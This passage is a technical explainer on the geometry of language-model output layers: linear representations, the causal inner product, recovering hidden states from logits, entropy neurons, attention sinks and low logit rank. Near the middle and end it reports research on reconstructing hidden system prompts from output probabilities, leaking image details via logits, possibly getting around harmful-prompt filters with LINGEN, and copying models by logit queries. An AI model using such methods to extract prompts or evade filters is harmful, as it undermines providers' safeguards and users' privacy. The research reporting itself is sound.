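*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle et al., 2024) studies models that produce identical next-token distributions. The hidden states of two such models are related by an invertible linear map if the models have the same width and if the hidden states and the differences between rows of W both span all d dimensions. Otherwise, the match holds only within certain subspaces. Under suitable conditions, linear properties are shared by all such models or by none. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". An invertible linear map keeps parallel lines parallel but generally doesn't preserve right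 angles.

Steering vectors and probes also change differently under an invertible linear map M. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that if the hidden state h becomes Mh, a steering vector v must become Mv to have the same effect, while a probe must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of M to give the same reading. Using a probe as a steering vector, as many studies do, therefore works in some coordinates but not in others. Converting one into the other requires choosing an inner product, which defines lengths and angles.

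This argument is weaker for a complete transformer than for its output layer alone, because normalization allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve angles. But normalization fixes angles only in x, before the gain is applied, so moving the gain from the normalization into W still changes the angles between final hidden states h without changing the model's output. Even a well-defined angle need not reflect similarity in meaning.

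### An inner product from the vocabulary

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) choose the inner product based on meaning. They represent a concept such as male or female by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". If the difference between the two words' rows in the output matrix points in the same direction for every pair, that direction is a linear probe for the concept, because the log-odds within each pair are proportional to the direction's dot product with h.

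Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. English or French is separable from male or female, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all the combinations. Park and colleagues require separable concepts to be perpendicular. To turn this into a formula, they assume that for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept carries no information about the value of the other. This leads to the causal inner product

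⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(w)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(w) is the covariance matrix of the rows of W, with every token counted equally. It is the ordinary dot product after whitening, a linear transformation that gives the rows the same variance in every direction. The assumptions leave d numbers undetermined, and the authors set them all to 1 without claiming a reason for it.

An advantage of this choice is that the outputs determine it. Changing the coordinates of the rows of W also changes their covariance matrix, and the two changes cancel exactly. Adding the same vector to every row also makes no difference.

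The inner product also converts probes into steering vectors. Multiplying a concept's direction γ by Cov(w)⁻¹ gives a vector that should change that concept without changing any concept separable from it. Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. After "Long live the", adding the male-to-female vector changed the most likely next token from "king" to "queen". Across 15 similar prompts, adding the vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" but hardly changed those of "King" against "king".

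Under the causal inner product, most separable pairs among 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular, while related concepts, such as different verb forms, were not. The ordinary dot product gave a similar but less clear pattern in LLaMA-2, which the authors did not expect. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product failed to reflect meaning, but the causal inner product still worked.

### Objections and later tests

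Near-perpendicular concepts are weaker evidence than they seem. In the toy model, the inverse covariance matrix has rows (6, 3) and (3, 6). The steps from "help" to "fish" and from "food" to "fish" are perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, but 60 degrees apart under the causal one, which also makes all three tokens equally distant. The causal distances would be equal for any W whose three rows form a triangle. In general, when V is d + 1, whitening makes all tokens equally distant, so the geometry contains no information about the language.

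Real vocabularies are much larger than d, but at LLaMA-2's width of 4,096, even random directions are nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post, applied the whitening from this work and a follow-up paper to categories that shouldn't be perpendicular. Joy and sadness came out nearly perpendicular instead of opposite. Categories made up of random words were also nearly perpendicular. An untrained W gave the same results.

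The objection is convincing about perpendicularity, but it doesn't explain why related concepts in LLaMA-2 were not perpendicular, or why word pairs for the same concept differed in a common direction much more often than random pairs did. It doesn't explain the steering results either. Those results concern log-odds, though, and in their 2026 paper Park and colleagues themselves object that log-odds can stay constant while probabilities change a great deal.

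Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested whether the causal inner product helps transfer concept directions between languages. They whitened the directions before aligning the two languages, using either the true covariance matrix or one with the same eigenvalues (the variances along its main directions) but random directions. Over 17 models and four language pairs, the true matrix beat plain alignment in 50.3% of cases and the random one in 51.0%. Whitening with the true directions had no measurable advantage in this task. The task doesn't directly test whether separable concepts are perpendicular.

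Another of their results fits the 2023 theory better. Differences between rows of W lay mostly in directions where the rows vary a lot, while concept directions in the hidden states lay mostly where the rows vary little. Multiplying by Cov(w)⁻¹, as the theory requires, shrinks the high-variance directions and stretches the low-variance ones. But in 4 of the 17 models, the hidden-state directions did not lean towards low variance any more than random directions did.

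Whitening also has some practical support. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector into a few features, on the rows of W. Without whitening, the researchers found no coherent meaning in the features.

A more basic problem is that the 2023 inner product is the same in every context. The 2026 paper by Park and colleagues instead measures the distance between hidden states by how much the output changes. For a small step δ, the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions is about half of δᵀCδ, where C is the probability-weighted covariance from dual steering. C equals Cov(w) when all tokens are equally likely, so the 2023 inner product matches this geometry only in that case.

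In the toy model's first state, where "help" has a probability of 0.60 and "food" 0.01, the variance in C is 0.0099 for the first coordinate of h and 0.24 for the second. Measured by KL divergence, a small step along the second coordinate therefore changes the output about 24 times as much as an equal step along the first. In the second state, the reverse is true.

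## How much internal information reaches the logits

How much a change in the final hidden state h affects the output depends on its direction, so some information in h is hard to see in the output. But if W has rank d, every change in h changes some logits, so anyone who knows W can recover h exactly from the full logit vector.

### Recovering the hidden state

The hidden state follows from the logits z by the least-squares formula

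h = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀz,

which requires only that the columns of W be linearly independent. The logits of d tokens are enough if those tokens' rows are linearly independent. In the toy model, the logits of "help" and "food" are simply the two coordinates of h.

Log-probabilities also determine h, unless some direction in the hidden space raises all logits equally. The toy model has no such direction. After "Thanks for all the", the log-odds of "fish" against "food" are log(0.576 / 0.212) = 1, which is the first coordinate of h. The log-odds of "fish" against "help" give the second coordinate, also 1.

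In practice, rounding limits how precisely h can be recovered from the logits. If W has singular values of 10 and 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the logits can become an error in h of 0.001 along the direction with the larger singular value and 0.1 along the other. The final normalization discards the length of the residual stream vector, so that length can't be recovered from the logits.

The low dimension is useful for reconstructing hidden prompts from a model's outputs. The method in *Language Model Inversion* feeds next-token probabilities to a second model, which tries to predict the prompt. Compressing 32,000 probabilities into one vector of 768 numbers would lose information, so the method splits them into 42 pieces. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* instead uses a linear transformation of the hidden state, which preserves all the information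 in the probabilities. For a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, this would reduce 128,256 numbers to 4,096.

The smaller size allows the use of distributions from many generation steps, each of which may contain different information about the prompt. The paper concludes that next-token probabilities reveal considerably more about hidden prompts, such as a provider's system message, than earlier work had suggested.

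### Directions with little effect on the logits

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) reports about a dozen directions in GPT-2 Small that W maps almost to zero. With the normalization's gain folded into W, the singular values of W drop sharply to nearly zero around position 755 of 768. This may also be why Carlini and colleagues estimated the model's width as 757 rather than 768. Logits alone don't reveal whether W maps a direction almost to zero or the hidden states have almost no component along it.

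Some neurons in the last layer write almost entirely to these directions. A neuron is one entry in the hidden vector of a feed-forward step. The model multiplies the neuron's activation by a fixed output vector and adds the result to the residual stream. These neurons have unusually long output vectors, even though weight decay tends to shrink weights that don't improve predictions. Researchers call them entropy neurons because they change how spread out the predictions are.

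Entropy neurons affect the logits through the final normalization. Suppose the toy model gains a third dimension, and the third column of W is so close to zero that we can ignore it. If the residual stream is (1, 1, 1), RMSNorm divides it by 1, and "fish" gets its usual probability of 0.576. Now an entropy neuron adds (0, 0, 2). RMSNorm divides the new vector, (1, 1, 3), by 1.915, so the logits shrink from 1, 1 and 2 to 0.522, 0.522 and 1.044. The probability of "fish" falls to 0.457, while the ranking stays the same. Direct logit attribution would give this neuron a contribution of zero.

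Even here, the output reveals the size of the third coordinate, though not its sign. RMSNorm fixes the length of h, so we can calculate that size from the first two coordinates. With a dozen such directions, the logits would reveal the combined length of h's components along them, but not how it divides among them.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the measurement with the normalization's scale held fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and nearly all of it for some of the six. They found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA-2 7B.

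One of the six neurons counteracts overconfidence. When a passage of 100 tokens repeats, GPT-2 Small's predictions become highly confident. Limiting this neuron to its average activation from the first occurrence lowered the entropy of the predictions during the second by up to 70%. On ordinary web text, the neuron slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents very large losses when the prediction is confident but wrong.

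Directions that have little effect on the logits can also carry information between layers. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in LLaMA-2 models, or 256 of 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter version. The paper calls them dark because they barely show up when the logit lens applies W to an intermediate layer. Cancedda expected them to hold long-range information about the text, which the model could keep there without disturbing the next prediction.

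The experiments pointed to a different use, which is marking the token where attention heads put unneeded weight. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to often puts its weight on the first token, called an attention sink. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the feed-forward step in layer 3 gives the first token a very long vector that lies almost entirely in the dark directions. Later heads use this vector to recognize the sink. In the last few layers, the model replaces the vector with its prediction for the second token, so the signal is gone before the output layer.

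Cancedda measured the loss on 13,268 tokens of web text after removing various directions from the residual stream. Removing the dark directions raised the loss severely, even when they were removed only from the first token. Exchanging the dark components with those at the same position in another text did not cause the same increase. The first token has the same vector in every text, so the exchange changes every other token but leaves the attention sink intact. This is good evidence that the sink is the main use of the dark directions in these models.

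With the sink intact, the model still worked after some of the other directions were removed. Removing the weakest 25% of directions after layer 12, except the dark 5%, raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. Cancedda counts this as a low loss, but perplexity rose by about 31%, so these directions also matter to the model's predictions.

### What the top logits reveal

A linear probe on the full logits can read anything that a linear probe on h can, because the full logits determine h. A more practical question is how much a few logits reveal. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models that answer questions about images. They showed each model a picture and asked it to say in one word whether the picture contained a certain object, such as a blue cylinder. They then trained linear probes to predict other facts about the picture.

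Many of the pictures were computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects, some with added noise or blur. For Llama-3.2-11B, the accuracy in predicting the type of noise and the properties of the object in question was:

| Input to the probe | Noise type | Colour | Shape | Material | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33% | 12% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Hidden state, best layer | 100% | 78% | 100% | 78% | 83% |
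| 2 logits | 51% | 14% | 37% | 51% | 55% |
| About 40 logits | 94% | 60% | 90% | 60% | 67% |
| About 80 logits | 97% | 75% | 98% | 65% | 72% |
| About 600 logits | 100% | 78% | 100% | 76% | 81% |
| Simulated API, 20 logits visible | 88% | 36% | 62% | 60% | 66% |

About 600 logits were nearly as informative as the hidden state, although they give at most 600 independent measurements of a vector with several thousand coordinates. The information must therefore be present in many directions, or in directions that these logits happen to measure. The two logits for "yes" and "no" revealed very little about the object. They predicted the noise with 51% accuracy, which is only moderately above chance, and with just 37% accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B, though Fedzechkina and colleagues describe the accuracy as high.

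The rows with fixed numbers of logits overstate what an API customer could learn. The researchers chose the tokens whose logits reached the highest values anywhere in the training data and gave the probe those same tokens for every picture, whereas an API that returns the top 20 logits shows a different set each time. For the last row, the researchers replaced every logit outside each answer's top 20 with the lowest value in that top 20. Accuracy fell sharply but stayed above chance, with colour accuracy ranging from 36% to 56% across the three models.

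Some of the information also comes from the question, which always included the object's shape and often its colour, so the model could get these without the picture. But once the probes were given all the logits for variants of "yes" and "no", they also predicted properties that weren't in the question, though less accurately.

The top logits revealed less about the rest of the picture. The probe's average error in estimating the number of other objects was 0.73 using the hidden state, 0.88 using about 600 logits and 1.59 using the simulated API, compared with 2.00 for the baseline. In ordinary photographs, when the question was about something else, a probe detected whether a person was present with 93% accuracy using the hidden state, 90% using more than 500 logits and 58% using the simulated API, compared with 50% by chance.

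In tests on two of the properties, probes beat chance after training on as few as 100 queries and improved little beyond about 5,000. The researchers worry that a model's answer to a harmless question could leak private details of an uploaded image. The results support this concern when a customer can see many logits. With only 20, the logits leak a little information about details unrelated to the question.

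### More features than logit directions

A hidden state can represent more than d features if their directions aren't all perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. It works when only a few features are active at once. In two dimensions, three features can have directions 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866).

If only one feature is active, at strength 1, its direction has a dot product of 1 with the hidden state, and the other two directions have dot products of −0.5. Three linear probes with a threshold at zero can therefore identify the active feature every time.

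Yet the three features can't have three independent effects on the logits. Multiplying their directions by the toy model's W gives

| | help | food | fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of feature 2 | −0.5 | 0.866 | 0.366 |
| Effect of feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.866 | −1.366 |

The rows sum to zero, so activating all three features equally has no effect, and activating the first two has exactly the opposite effect of activating the third.

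The gap can be much larger in a wide model. Suppose 100,000 features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and 50 of them are active at strength 1. Each feature's probe should read 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it is not, but the overlaps between directions add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.11. With a threshold of 0.5, the probes would misclassify fewer than one of the 100,000 features on average. But the features' effects on the logits span at most 4,096 dimensions, so at least 95,904 of these effects are weighted sums of the others.

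A feature can also have almost no effect on the output if it lies along a direction that W maps to nearly zero. A probe applied to the hidden state still reads it as well as any other feature of the same strength. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it.

All of this concerns the final hidden state. A feature in an earlier layer can also influence later attention heads and feed-forward layers, as the attention sink does. These computations are nonlinear, so the feature may have its own effect on the generated text even if its direct effect on the logits duplicates that of other features.

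### Low rank across continuations

The logits at one position cover only the next token, and information that doesn't affect that token may matter later in the text. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) tested whether a matrix that includes these later effects has low rank. Each row of this extended logit matrix corresponds to a prompt, and each column to a pair of a continuation and a token. The entry is the token's centred log-probability after the prompt followed by the continuation.

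The output layer does not force this matrix to have low rank. Suppose that a model with d = 1 receives three prompts, each followed by one of three continuations. Its hidden state is 1 if the prompt and the continuation have the same number and 0 otherwise:

| | Continuation 1 | Continuation 2 | Continuation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

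All nine logit vectors are multiples of the single column of W, so the ordinary matrix, with one vector per row, has rank 1. The extended matrix has three rows, each containing the three logit vectors for one prompt side by side. No row is a weighted sum of the others, so the matrix has rank 3. With more prompts and continuations, the rank could grow without limit while d stays at 1.

The extended matrix has low rank if the prompt affects all later predictions through a short list of numbers, and the continuation changes those numbers only by a linear map. Golowich and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary. The extended matrix has rank at most d at every position exactly when the model is equivalent to one that keeps a state of d numbers, multiplies it by a matrix that depends on each new token and its position, and computes the logits linearly from the result. A transformer's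 layers are nonlinear, so its design does not guarantee low rank.

The researchers built the matrix for five small models, including OLMo-7B and the non-transformer Mamba-1.4B, using up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations. To save memory, they kept only the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation. Since 50 is far below the width of these models, the ordinary softmax bottleneck does not limit the rank of this smaller matrix.

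Unlike the ordinary logits, the extended matrix has no sharp drop in its singular values, so it has no clear numerical rank. The i-th singular value falls roughly in proportion to i^(−α), with α about 0.536 for OLMo-7B. When α is above 1/2, the rank needed for a given relative error stays bounded as the matrix grows, but when α is below 1/2, a small error requires a rank proportional to the size of the matrix. An untrained version of OLMo-1B had an α of 0.374, so the low-rank structure comes from training. Shrinking the matrix up to 16-fold barely changed the fit.

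The measured α is only just above the threshold, so the result is much weaker in practice than "low rank" suggests. At α = 0.536, the bound on the relative error falls as the rank to the power −0.036, so halving the bound requires multiplying the rank by more than 200 million. The researchers also note that α tends to decrease slightly as the matrix grows. They exclude the largest singular value from the fit, so α alone doesn't determine how good an approximation is.

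A generation experiment shows more clearly how much the approximation preserves. The method, LINGEN, finds weights that express a target prompt's row as a weighted sum of other prompts' rows. At each step, it appends the text generated so far to each of those prompts, collects their logits from the model, combines the logits using the weights, and samples a token. The model never receives the target prompt during generation.

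For 50 targets from Wikipedia, LINGEN with OLMo-1B produced 15-token continuations that clearly used the target prompt. Its predictions were closer in KL divergence to the model's own than those of three alternatives: the model limited to the last five tokens, an earlier training checkpoint, and LINGEN with weights fitted only to the first token after the prompt. Weights fitted to the first token predicted that token well but later ones much worse. This shows that the extended matrix contains structure absent from the ordinary one.

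LINGEN still beat these alternatives when the other prompts were nonsense made of shuffled tokens, though its predictions became less accurate. One continuation of a text about an Oklahoma radio station mentioned Tulsa, even though the model had seen only shuffled tokens and the new text.

The researchers suggest that a similar method could get around filters that block harmful prompts, but they did not test this. Fitting the weights required querying the model on the target prompt, which such a filter would block. They expect an attacker could fit the weights on another model instead, since different models share much of this structure. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the experiment used 40,000 other prompts and each new token requires the logits for all of them.

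If the rank is exactly d, Golowich and colleagues prove that an outsider can learn a close copy of the whole model in polynomial time by querying logits for chosen texts. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, text samples alone would not be enough. The method described earlier recovers only the last layer, W, whereas this result covers the model's entire behaviour up to a fixed text length.

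Real models have only approximately low rank. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) gives a new theorem that allows for some error, but the error must shrink in proportion to 1/r^C, where r is the rank and C is some large constant. In OLMo-2-1B, the measured error shrinks as about 1/r^0.1, so halving it takes roughly 1,000 times the rank. The guarantee therefore doesn't yet apply to the models measured in the paper. A simplified version of the algorithm, run on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, produced a rank-4,000 copy that generates readable but clumsy sentences.
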